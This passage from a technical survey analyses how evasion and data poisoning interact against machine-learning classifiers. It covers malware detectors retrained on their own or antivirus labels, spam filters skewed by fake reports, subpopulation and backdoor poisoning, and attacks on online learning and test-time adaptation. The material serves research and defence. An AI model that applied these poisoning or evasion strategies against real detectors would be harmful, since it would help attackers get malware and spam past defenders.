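The easiest source of labels is the classifier itself. If a defender keeps every verdict as a label, every evasive item that passes is mislabeled, so τ is 100% for successful evasion. Failed attempts are labeled correctly, however, so an attacker who experiments on the live system may make it harder to evade. If the classifier labels items at 2.2 as malicious and they come to make up 25% of the malicious class, the boundary moves down to 1.78.

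Self-labelling can degrade a classifier even without an attacker. DroidEvolver, a detector for Android malware, was updated using its own predictions to avoid manual labelling. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed biases from the original evaluation and found that the detector's performance soon collapsed as the model, in their words, "poisons itself". Minnei and colleagues tested the general approach on the EMBER malware dataset with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The detector that was never retrained had an F1 of 0.66, while those retrained on their own confident predictions had between 0.55 and 0.61. Using more of these labels mostly made performance worse.

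The mistakes may favour an evader. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) found that classifiers on two Android datasets were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps, because malware changes more. If the defender sets the same confidence requirement for both classes, the new training data will contain too many "harmless" labels. Forcing the system to accept more "malware" labels can also make the classifier worse. When Minnei and colleagues did this with a linear classifier on Android apps, many of the added labels were wrong, and the F1 was as low as 0.71, compared with 0.80 without retraining.

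More careful self-labelling can work. Alam and colleagues set separate, changing thresholds for the two classes and train on blends of examples so that the classifier's confidence better matches its accuracy. Their method beat the alternatives on five datasets. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) infers labels from image versions of Windows programs, removes the doubtful ones, and trains a second classifier on graphs of how each program runs. It matched leading methods that had the true labels of 300 new samples. But both methods are designed for malware that drifts over time. An attacker who deliberately makes the classifier confident in wrong labels is a harder test, since a filter based on confidence would keep those labels.

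Another option is to take labels from a different detector. The mislabelling rate is then the share of evasive inputs that also fool the second detector, which is how Košťál and Jureček define τ. Their results for several malware generators suggest how much this rate can vary. The generator AMG, which had learned to evade the EMBER classifier, evaded it 54% of the time. It evaded MalConv, a neural network, 11% of the time and commercial antivirus products 2.3% of the time on average. In the example above, rates like these would leave the boundary lower than before the attack. But another generator, MalwareTotal, evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time when it could practise on them. A second detector is therefore a good source of labels only if the attacker doesn't know which one it is or can't test against it.

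When a filter learns from user reports, an attacker may be able to get ordinary spam through by falsifying the reports instead of disguising the message. Webmail providers ask users to mark messages as spam or not spam. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control compromised accounts and had those accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes caused filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, and according to the paper, the spammers could keep using the same addresses for longer. The attack requires enough accounts to outvote honest users.

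This kind of attack happens in practice. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein reports that the most common form of poisoning is "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. The boundary shifts the same way in the example, although an attacker can also cause this with false reports, without evading the classifier.

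Human review gives the best labels, and reviewing a fraction of the inputs can be nearly as good as reviewing them all. When experts labelled 10% of each month's programs in EMBER, the best method for selecting those programs gave an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.914 when they labelled everything. When they labelled only 1%, the best method gave 0.783, and one method did slightly worse than no retraining because it picked an unrepresentative sample. Minnei and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. This is a reasonable simplification for ordinary drift, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make inputs that an expert would also misjudge.

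Expert labels are also slow to get. Alam and colleagues point out that automatic analysis of suspicious programs already involves long queues, and that human analysts are even scarcer. Attackers benefit whether the defender runs an outdated classifier while waiting for good labels or retrains now on worse ones.

An attacker can poison a classifier even when every label is correct. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender labels every file correctly but has no time to notice subtle changes, so their attacker can plant a backdoor by submitting harmless programs that carry the trigger. This attack doesn't require an earlier successful evasion. Undetected evasive malware, by contrast, poisons the classifier only if it is mislabeled.

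### Moving the boundary in a single domain

Few attackers could supply 25% of the email that a large provider considers legitimate, but they would not have to if the classifier treats different domains separately.

Suppose the items in the example fall into two domains, such as messages about invoices and all other messages, and the classifier has a separate threshold for each. Invoices make up 5% of the harmless items and 5% of the malicious ones, so an attacker who supplies 25% of the harmless invoices supplies only about 1.25% of all harmless items. The threshold for invoices moves from 2 to 2.24, and the altered target, at 2.2, still passes if it is an invoice. Over both domains, the classifier makes about 1.5 more errors per 10,000 clean items, which no routine test would detect. If the classifier had one threshold for everything, the same poison would move it only to 2.01, and the target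 would fail.

A small domain also has a drawback for the attacker, because an expert can check all the poison. The evasive items at 1.9 are now only about 0.6% of the training data, and about 1.1% of ordinary items are as close to the boundary, so an expert who examined the closest 2% would see every evasive item. If the attacker moves the items down to 1.0, the expert would have to examine about 16% of the data to be sure of finding them, but the attacker then needs 40% of the harmless invoices. The defender's overall error rate is nearly useless for detecting this attack, but reviewing a small share of the data near the boundary could be enough, provided the attacker doesn't know about the review.

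Real classifiers rarely have an explicit threshold for each domain, so the effect of retraining depends on whether the learning algorithm can bend the boundary in one place without moving the rest. *Fragile Giants* demonstrates this with points on a plane. After an attack on one group of points, the straight boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labelled points in neighbouring groups held it in place. A neural network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

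The same pattern appeared in 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data, where the attacker flipped the labels of training items from one group. The strongest attack common to all three datasets used two poisoned samples for each clean one from the group. Under this attack, the damage to the group's accuracy was greater for the largest models than for the smallest, by 89% on census records, 45% on internet comments and 22% on photographs of celebrities. On one group of 314 comments, a very small language model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and a medium-sized one lost 82. Model size made little difference for the largest groups, because the poison made up enough of the dataset to move even inflexible boundaries.

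Jagielski and colleagues found something similar when they compared two ways of training the same language model on film reviews. Poisoning lowered accuracy in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 6 points when they updated only the last layers, and by 30 points when they updated the whole model. They also measured how much the damage spread beyond the chosen groups. On small photographs, with one poisoned sample for each clean one, a large network lost 62 points of accuracy on the five worst-hit groups and only 1.3 points on other images. With half as much poison, the loss in the five worst-hit groups was 29 points.

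These figures are for the most vulnerable of about 100 groups, so an attacker targeting a particular domain should expect a smaller effect. The attacker could also set the labels, and the poison consisted of natural items given false ones. The experiments show that poison can move a boundary locally, but evasive inputs may do so less efficiently because they have to pass a classifier first.

Poisoning may not work well on very small domains. In *Fragile Giants*, the smallest groups of comments and photographs lost an average of only 4 and 9 points respectively, even under strong attacks. The models didn't generalise from a few poisoned samples to the rest of the group. Groups that the models could recognise easily were more vulnerable. In census records, which state a person's sex and education, a group with 3% of the training data could lose up to 80 points. The figure was about 25 for a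 group of that size in the photographs, where the model has to infer traits such as age from pixels. An attacker would therefore do best with a small domain that has enough examples to learn from and obvious distinguishing features, and a single malware family might well fit that description.

Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility result makes the dependence on local learning precise. They consider a dataset of $n$ items drawn from $k$ separate subpopulations, and learners that are "locally dependent", which means that they decide how to classify each subpopulation from that subpopulation alone. They prove that some attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned samples leaves every such learner with less than a 1/2 chance of producing the classifier it would have produced without the attack. *Fragile Giants* has a related theorem for flipped labels. If a subpopulation makes up a share $\gamma$ of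 the data, an attack of size $2\gamma n$ makes the learner misclassify it with probability

$$1 - e^{-9\gamma n/5}$$

With only five expected items in the subpopulation, this is already above 99.9%. A learner that minimises its errors and considers only one subpopulation must choose the most common label there, so an attacker whose examples outnumber the clean ones determines that label.

These theorems don't apply directly to the invoice example. They assume the attacker can add about as many poisoned samples as the subpopulation has members, or more. The example has only one evasive item for every six clean items in the domain, which is far too few to outweigh them. The theorems also concern unaltered items throughout a subpopulation, while the evader only needs the boundary to move by 0.2 so that an altered item can pass. A defence that stops a small dose of evasive inputs therefore wouldn't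 contradict the impossibility result.

Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why even the full attack may fail in practice. First, real learners don't always make one decision for a whole subpopulation. In the paper's experiments, no subpopulation fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned samples for each clean one. Second, the proof covers only automatic defences. A person with a carefully labelled test set for each domain could notice the damage, but would need to know in advance which domains to test.

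### Reaching the next target

A flexible learner can create the opposite problem for an attacker by fitting the poison so closely that no other items benefit. If the classifier in the example learned that items at exactly 1.9 are harmless and otherwise kept its boundary at 2, the target at 2.2 would still fail.

Yang and colleagues saw a version of this when they poisoned the drift detector CADE with harmless programs carrying a trigger. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE compresses each program into a few numbers and must be able to reconstruct the program from them. There was too little room near the centre of the harmless class to keep many different poisoned programs apart, so the detector learned to put programs with the trigger elsewhere, which made malware with the same trigger look unusual. The effect was strongest on Android apps, which have 16,978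 features to reconstruct. It may be specific to detectors of this design, but it shows that a more flexible model isn't always easier to poison.

When a classifier uses many features, the direction in which retraining moves the boundary matters as well as the distance. If a spammer got earlier messages past a filter by adding work words, retraining on those messages may have made the filter treat work words as stronger evidence of legitimate mail. This helps the spammer's next message if it also contains added work words, but may not help at all if the spammer misspells the sales words instead.

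The target also has to arrive after the defender retrains and before anyone corrects the labels. If a later review finds the evasive items and marks them malicious, the boundary in the example moves from 2.24 to 1.74. An attacker who last month could get an item that started at 3.2 past the classifier can now do so only with items that start below 2.74.

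## Experiments on classifiers that learn from evasive inputs

Košťál and Jureček tested the retraining loop directly by varying how much disguised malware entered a classifier's training data and how much of it was mislabeled. They started with RawMal-TF, a public collection of real Windows malware in two parts, one sorted into 17 families and the other into 14 types, such as trojans and spyware.

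They ran these programs through five automatic generators, which try to disguise a program without breaking it and check whether a detector still flags the result. For each program, they kept the version with the lowest malware score from the EMBER classifier, preferring smaller files where possible. This produced 44,347 disguised programs for the family-labelled dataset and 33,596 for the type-labelled one. Of the programs EMBER had originally detected, 98.4% in the first dataset and 92.2% in the second now evaded it.

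EMBER is easy to evade, though. It missed 58% of the family-labelled programs even before anyone disguised them. A newer version, EMBER2024, caught 97.6% of the same programs, and the generators had relatively little success against it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study also resisted the generators well.

### Ninety-nine classifiers per dataset

Košťál and Jureček poisoned a new classifier that they had trained on RawMal-TF's data. It used EMBER's features and learning method, which combines many decision trees. They retrained it with disguised malware making up nine different proportions of the training data, from 0.1% to 20%. For each proportion, they tried eleven mislabelling rates τ, from 0 to 100%, which produced 99 classifiers for each dataset. They measured the evasion rate on disguised malware kept out of training, and F1 on ordinary test files.

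The rise in the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8% came from the family-labelled data, at a dose of 0.5% with every label wrong. F1 barely changed even at much larger doses:

| F1 on ordinary files | Dose 0.1% | Dose 0.5% | Dose 5% | Dose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 0.9961 | 0.9965 | 0.9963 | 0.9959 |
| Half of the labels wrong | 0.9959 | 0.9962 | 0.9943 | 0.9909 |
| All labels wrong | 0.9958 | 0.9960 | 0.9939 | 0.9913 |

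The lowest F1 among all 99 classifiers was 0.9890, so routine testing would have given little warning even at the highest doses.

### Where wrong labels begin to outweigh right ones

On the family-labelled data, adding disguised files with a τ of 0 or 10% lowered the evasion rate at every dose, apart from small fluctuations. Adding files with a τ of 20% or more raised it at every dose. On the type-labelled data, where the unpoisoned classifier accepted 72.9% of the disguised malware, adding the files still lowered the evasion rate at a τ of 20%, and did so at some doses at 30%.

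Part of the difference probably comes from the starting points. A classifier that already accepts most disguised malware has many mistakes to correct and few right answers to lose. Suppose it accepts a share $p$ of such malware. Suppose also that a correct label on a file it would have accepted corrects one mistake, and that a wrong label on a file it would have caught causes one. The gains and losses then cancel when

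$$p(1-\tau) = (1-p)\,\tau, \quad \text{which means} \quad \tau = p$$

This simple model puts the turning points at 26% for the family-labelled data and 73% for the type-labelled data. It gets their order right, but the real turning points came much earlier, between 10% and 20% for the first and at around 30% for the second. To match these, a wrong label would have to do roughly twice as much harm as a right label does good in the first dataset, and about six times as much in the second. So a mostly accurate source of labels may not be good enough for defenders.

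Whether a real source of labels falls below the turning point depends on the attacker's tools. AMG rarely fools commercial antivirus products, so its files would be useful training data, but MalwareTotal's files would poison the classifier if the attacker could refine them against the product that supplies the labels.

### How far the malware results generalise

Košťál and Jureček set τ themselves instead of letting a second detector label the files. A real detector's mistakes would not be spread evenly across generators. It might mislabel nearly all of one generator's files and label the rest correctly. Retraining could then make the classifier easier to evade with that generator and harder to evade with the others, a difference that an average evasion rate would not show.

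The same generators produced the training and test files, and one of them, Pesidious, made 47.5% of the final family-labelled set. If a generator leaves regular traces, the classifier may have learned that those traces mean "harmless". That still helps an attacker who keeps using the same generator, but the jump to 92.8% is weak evidence about malware disguised in other ways.

The classifier trained on the family-labelled dataset also failed to learn to recognise malware in general. When Košťál and Jureček tested it on the type-labelled files, it caught only 27.5% of the malware and had an F1 of 0.43, whereas the classifier trained on the type-labelled data had an F1 of 0.93 on the family-labelled files. They attribute the poor result to limited diversity in the family-labelled data. The type-labelled results are therefore a better guide to practice, but their baseline was already 72.9%,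 so poisoning could add at most 27 points.

Pesidious also sometimes returned the same output for different programs, 332 times on the family-labelled data and 2,143 times on the type-labelled data. Košťál and Jureček discovered this only after the poisoning experiments. They removed the faulty files from the published dataset and expect that the effect on the results was minor. Identical files in both the training and test sets would make the labels look more influential than they are, so the type-labelled results deserve a little more caution. Nobody checked whether the disguised programs still worked.

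### Evading the labeller instead of the classifier

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Yang, Lie and Papernot who studied drift detectors, tested in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* how detectors are affected by training on labels from antivirus products that an attacker has evaded. Antivirus engines rely heavily on specific byte patterns, while learned detectors usually classify a file by features of the whole file. A very small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features a learned detector uses.

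Yang and colleagues collected about 241,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and trained eight detectors that used six different kinds of features. They picked 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. Both the engines and the clean detectors labelled all 60 correctly. For each target, the researchers made a slightly altered copy that the engines mislabelled, along with some variants of that copy. They added these to the training data with the wrong labels and retrained every detector from scratch. Then they tested the detectors on the original, unaltered targets.

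One version of the experiment used labels from a single engine, Microsoft Defender, and another used the combined labels of 13 engines. In the second version, a file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines accepted it.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data for all 60 targets | Targets misjudged, one engine | Targets misjudged, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
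| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The paper's main result is the bottom right figure, 92.08%, with poison making up 0.06% of the training data per target. But the detectors were trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.71% of the data. Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning for a single target, using one malicious program (the WannaCry ransomware) and one harmless one (the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus). With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misclassified both programs. This supports the 0.06% figure, but two programs are a small sample.

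The poisoning again had little effect on overall accuracy. The detectors' average F1 on clean files was 97.43% without poison and at most 0.15 points lower with it. With only five files per target, the detectors differed greatly in how easy they were to poison. Under the 13-engine labels, two detectors that turn programs into images misjudged 85% and 23% of the targets.

One would expect a detector to misclassify a file after training on 100 mislabeled near-copies of it. The experiment measured errors only on the 60 target files and on clean files, so it doesn't show whether the damage spreads to the rest of a target's malware family. The damage would have to spread for an attacker to get a whole domain of programs past the detector, but not to get one particular program through.

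The biggest doubt is whether attackers can get their files mislabelled. Yang and colleagues checked 60 altered files on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 25.9 engines flagged the altered harmless programs, up from none. Many dataset builders use a threshold of about 10, so getting harmless software labelled as malicious looks practical. For the malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 engines to 29.4, which is still far too many for a "harmless" label. The experiment therefore shows that malware could poison detectors if it were mislabelled as harmless, and that it evades 13 engines that the attacker can test against. It doesn't show that malware can evade a service as large as VirusTotal.

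Yang and colleagues also assumed that the victims would collect the poisoned files and train on them. Some defenders remove near-duplicates or check where files came from, which would make an attack that depends on 100 similar files much harder.

### Models that update on every batch

In the experiments so far, the defender collected data, labelled it and retrained. Some systems instead update on each new batch of data as it arrives, so an attacker can respond to the model's current state. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to make a model fail suddenly. The attacker first alters a series of batches so that accuracy stays roughly normal but the model becomes sensitive to one later batch. A single update on that later batch then makes accuracy drop sharply.

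The mathematics explains how even a clean final batch can be harmful. Write $g_T$ for the gradient of the loss on the final batch and $g_V$ for the gradient on a separate set of validation data. An update with step size β changes the validation loss to approximately

$$L(V, \theta - \beta g_T) \approx L(V, \theta) - \beta\, g_V \cdot g_T$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the update lowers the loss. The attacker first steers the model to parameters where the product is strongly negative, so that an ordinary learning step makes the model worse.

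In a simulation on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 82.09% after 1,000 preparatory updates. One more update, on a clean batch, reduced it to 27.66%. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. A monitor that stops training when accuracy falls would have had time to react to a gradual decline, but not to such a sudden drop.

The simulated attacker had unusual power, with access to the model's current state and often control over every image in a batch. In the online learning experiments, where the attacker could alter images only slightly, the largest drop from a single update was about 12 points. The drop was about half as large when the attacker altered 10% of each batch instead of all of it.

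Pang and colleagues describe their preparation as magnifying the effect of the final batch. Their online-learning results include the four measurements needed to check whether the combination beats the sum. These are the changes in accuracy from the final update, with changes to the poisoned final batch limited to 16/255 of the pixel range:

| | Clean final batch | Poisoned final batch |
|---|---|---|
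| No preparation | +0.69 points | −2.53 points |
| Basic preparation | −3.95 points | −3.54 points |

Measured in points of accuracy lost, the interaction is 3.54 − 3.95 − 2.53 − 0.69 = −3.63. The combination did less damage than the sum of the separate effects, and slightly less than preparation with a clean batch. In the strongest version, the attacker also kept improving the final batch during preparation and raised a training setting called momentum. Accuracy then fell by 11.09 points. But preparation with higher momentum and a clean final batch lowered accuracy by 8.23 points, so the interaction was about −0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given the noise.

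The result was different in federated learning, where many devices send updates to a shared model. A poisoned final batch left accuracy 6 points lower than a clean one did after 50 preparatory steps, and 32 points lower after 500. The preparation and the final batch reinforced each other, although the attacker was also improving the final batch during the preparation.

Neither result settles how evasion and poisoning interact, because both stages are poisoning. The final batch causes harm by changing the model, and Pang and colleagues measured that harm on ordinary test images.

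### Models that adapt to the inputs they classify

Evasion and poisoning come closest to being the same act in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. For example, a model trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog unless it adapts to foggy ones. Because the model changes during use, an altered input can affect its answers to other people's inputs almost at once.

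There are two common routes for this influence. One is batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four inputs have internal values of 0, 2, 4 and 2. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the third input's rescaled value is 1.4. If an attacker who controls the fourth input raises its value from 2 to 10, the mean becomes 4 and the third input's rescaled value falls to 0, though that input is unchanged. The attacker's input can also affect predictions on other inputs by changing the model's weights. Many methods adjust the weights to make the model more confident in its predictions, which can make it more confident in wrong ones.

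*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced the first attack of this kind. A small fraction of malicious inputs was enough to hijack several adaptation methods, according to a summary in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which extends such attacks to models that adapt separately for each user. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) attacked four methods and found them generally vulnerable.

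These early attacks made assumptions that favoured the attacker. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, point out that the 2023 attacker could see the model's live weights and other users' inputs, while Cong's attacker injected all the poison before adaptation began. They repeated the comparison with an attacker who knew only the original model, saw only their own inputs and had to attack while the model was in use. They concluded that the adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the 2023 attack raised the average error of seven methods from 18.28% to 20.05%.

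Su and colleagues then designed stronger attacks under the same restrictions, and the best one raised the average error to 36.25%. Error varied widely between methods. The error of TENT, a simple method that updates on every input, rose from 19.72% to 73.86%. CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time so that no single batch has much influence, stayed below 18%.

A model that did not adapt got 43.81% of these images wrong. Even under the strongest attack, adapting was better on average. It was far better with CoTTA and ROID but much worse with TENT. The risk seems to come mostly from careless ways of adapting.

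Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the true labels of other users' inputs. They observe that an attacker wouldn't know these labels even with an insider's help. Earlier attacks became weak without them. Their attack works without the labels and sometimes did more damage than attacks that use them, adding over 4 points of error in certain cases on corrupted CIFAR-10. But they still gave the attacker the model's current weights, so this result is about the worst case.

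*R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker resubmits inputs that the model has already misclassified, and the model trains on its own wrong answers until it collapses. This is a small version of the retraining loop, with the classifier labelling its own training data. An ordinary user could cause the same collapse by accident.

The newest attack, in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), tries to make the model give a chosen answer to inputs that carry a trigger pattern, without changing its answers to other inputs. The attacker's own altered inputs, in the same batch as the victims', make the model respond to the trigger. The attacker does not alter the victims' inputs directly, so the trigger has to reach them some other way, perhaps as a sticker on an object that the victim photographs.

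Those inputs raised the share of images with a wave-like trigger that received the chosen answer from about 3% to between 90% and 96%, depending on the adaptation method. The overall distribution of answers hardly changed, so a defender who watched for a sudden excess of one class would have seen little. Averaging the model's weights over time reduced the success rate to about 13%, but a simple adjustment to the attack raised it to 41%. Weight averaging may therefore protect less well against an attack on a few chosen inputs than against errors in general.

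For this attack to work, the attacker probably has to supply a large share of each batch. Nguyen and Nguyen prepared it on simulated batches in which the attacker supplied 40% to 60% of the inputs. One user would rarely supply that much of a batch on a busy public service, but might on a small one.

### Which experiments can show an interaction

Rifat and colleagues use a division of risk that makes clear what an experiment has to measure. The natural risk of a model θ is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. Its boundary risk is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some change within the attacker's budget. Together they give the error rate under the best possible evasion:

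$$R(\theta) = R_{\text{nat}}(\theta) + R_{\text{bdy}}(\theta)$$

Let θ′ be the model after poisoning. Putting these risks into the formula for the interaction cancels both natural risks and leaves

$$I = R_{\text{bdy}}(\theta') - R_{\text{bdy}}(\theta)$$

The interaction is the increase in boundary risk. It can be negative when poisoning causes many errors on unaltered inputs, because an input the model already misclassifies no longer counts towards boundary risk.

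Most of the experiments on adaptation measured only natural risk, the error rate on unaltered inputs. TENT's natural risk, for example, rose from 19.72% to 73.86%, but this does not show whether evasion also became easier.

| Experiment | What it measured | What is missing for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Košťál and Jureček | Disguised malware, with and without poisoning | The same programs without the disguise |
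| Yang and colleagues | Unaltered targets, with and without poisoning | Altered targets, with and without poisoning |
| Pang and colleagues, online learning | All four combinations of two attacks | Evasion, since both attacks are poisoning |
| Su and colleagues | Other users' unaltered inputs, with and without poisoning | Altered versions of those inputs |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Inputs with the trigger, with and without poisoning | How often the same inputs get the chosen answer without the trigger |

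Košťál and Jureček come closest to measuring an interaction between evasion and poisoning, and their results on ordinary malware make the earlier estimate of more than 60 points more precise. The unpoisoned family-labelled classifier missed 0.8% of that malware. The classifier with the 0.5% dose had an F1 of 0.9960, so it also missed at most 0.8%. If the same rates held for the undisguised versions of the test files, the expected evasion rate under both attacks would be between 26% and 27%, whether one adds the effects, treats them as independent, adds log-odds or multiplies error rates. The actual rate was 92.8%, so the interaction would be about 67 points, and no change of scale would remove it.

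## How poisoned training data makes later evasion easier

In the retraining loop, evasive inputs become poison when someone labels them wrongly. An attacker can also poison the training data first, so that the trained classifier is easier to evade. In most experiments on this, the attacker makes small changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. These attacks can greatly reduce how much an evader must change an input, sometimes with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. But several of them lose most or all of their effect when the attacker can alter only a fifth of the training data.

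### Gaps, gradients and curvature

A simple estimate shows what the poisoner has to change. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the classifier's score for the true class and its highest score for any other class. The margin is then roughly

$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}$$

where the denominator is the length of the gradient, or how fast the gap closes when the input moves in the steepest direction. For the sales pitch in the spam filter, this is 10/5 = 2. If poison halves the gap to 5, the margin falls to 1. If poison leaves the gap at 10 and doubles the gradient to 10, the margin also falls to 1. Doubling all the weights and the constant would achieve nothing, because the gap and the gradient would both double and the boundary would stay where it was.

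Tests on images usually limit the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. The denominator is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so a thousand features with a weight of 0.01 each help an evader as much as one feature with a weight of 10.

The estimate is exact for a straight boundary but can be badly wrong for a neural network, whose gradient may be almost zero at an input it classifies confidently. Curvature then matters more. Suppose the loss on an input starts out flat and has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction. A change of size $h$ raises the loss by about $\kappa h^2/2$, so if the answer flips once the loss has risen by $L$, the evader needs a change of

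$$h \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L}{\kappa}}$$

To halve this change, the poisoner has to make the curvature four times as large.

### Deferred Poisoning

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that increases the curvature of a network's loss. The attacker can alter the whole training set but doesn't know which network the victim will train. The attacker therefore uses a surrogate, alternating between training it on clean and altered images and adjusting the alterations to increase the curvature of its loss while keeping the loss low. In the main experiments, no pixel changes by more than 3/255 of its range.

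On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, a ResNet18 network classified 72% of ordinary validation images correctly with or without the poison. But the poisoned network was easier to evade. This table gives the average smallest change that fooled it, as a percentage of the size of the image:

| Evasion method | Clean training data | Poisoned training data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
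| FGSM, a single step along the gradient | 0.74% | 0.48% | 35% |
| PGD, many small steps | 0.50% | 0.42% | 16% |
| DeepFool, repeated estimates of the nearest boundary | 0.28% | 0.09% | 68% |

DeepFool's figures measure total distance and the other two measure the largest change to any pixel, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The poison was easier to detect on other datasets. It lowered the accuracy of three networks by at most 1 point on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered a VGG16 network's from 89% to 75%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect would notice that drop. Adding random noise to the test images could also reveal the poison. The clean VGG16 network still classified 80% of the noisy images correctly, while the poisoned one classified only 45%.

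The CIFAR-10 results include all four error rates needed to calculate an interaction. VGG16's error rate was 11% with no attack, 25% with only the poison, 35% with only FGSM and 86% with both. The interaction is 86 − 35 − 25 + 11 = 37 percentage points. The highest benchmark for combined damage here, which comes from multiplying the error rates, is only 80%, so the poison did more than push scores in the same direction as the evasion.

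However, the attacker has to poison much of the training data. When He et al. poisoned 40% of CIFAR-10, the smallest change needed to evade the network shrank by between 24% and 39%, depending on the evasion method, while accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. When they poisoned 20%, the network became slightly easier to evade with DeepFool but harder with FGSM and PGD.

They also tested four backdoors and concluded that backdoors do not make a model more vulnerable to evasion. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. The smallest change needed to evade the model shrank in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though always by less than under Deferred Poisoning. Backdoors may often reduce the margin somewhat as a side effect.

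### Shrinking a certified guarantee

One certified defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. It guarantees that this answer will stay the same if an evader changes the input by less than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of noisy copies that receive the most common and second most common answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of 99% to 1% gives a radius of 0.58, and a vote of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06. Poison can therefore leave every guarantee true and still make it nearly worthless.

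In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) poisoned training data to shrink the average certified radius of one class, adding correctly labelled images of that class with changes too small to see. For CIFAR-10's ship class, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the average radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The average change an actual evasion attack needed fell from 1.754 to 0.132.

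Much of this damage was visible without any evasion, since the share of ships that the smoothed classifier got right also fell, from 86% to 27%, and a misclassified ship counts as having a radius of zero. Among ships that the classifier still got right, the average radius fell from about 0.61 to 0.22, so the margins shrank too. These ships were probably the easier ones, in which case this comparison understates how much the poison shrank a typical ship's margin. The attack was less noticeable on handwritten eights with $\sigma = 0.5$, where it halved the average radius and lowered accuracy from 99% to 91%.

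Mehra and colleagues also worked out the best poison for a classifier with one feature and a straight-line fit. If the attacker can make only small changes, the best strategy is to move the target class's training items directly away from the other class. In the earlier example, harmless items average 0, malicious items average 4 and the boundary is at 2. If an attacker raises the scores of all the malicious training items by 0.5, their average becomes 4.5, the boundary moves to 2.25, and the altered target at 2.2 passes. Raising half of them by 1 point would have the same effect. Every label is still correct, and average error on clean items rises only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Adding correctly labelled evasive malware makes this classifier stricter, but making correctly labelled malware look more malicious than usual makes it more lenient.

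The attacker has to design the poison for the victim's training method, at least roughly. Poison designed for ordinary training lowered accuracy on the target class from 93% to 0.4% when the victim used that method, but had almost no effect when the victim trained with added noise. However, poison designed for one certified defence did transfer to others.

### Undoing adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender trains the classifier on examples that have each been changed in the most harmful way within a set limit. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a small statistical model to show how poisoned data can cancel the protection this gives against evasion.

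In their model, each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature averages $y$, and $d$ weak features each average only $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but many together predict it well. The weak features are also brittle, because an evader who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can flip each weak feature's average from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$.

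Suppose there are 300 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1/3. A classifier that uses all the features is almost always right on unaltered inputs, but it is right less than 0.1% of the time when an evader can change each feature by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time on unaltered inputs and 99.2% under the same evasion. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 produces the second classifier, because the changes it makes to the training inputs reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, so the classifier learns to ignore them.

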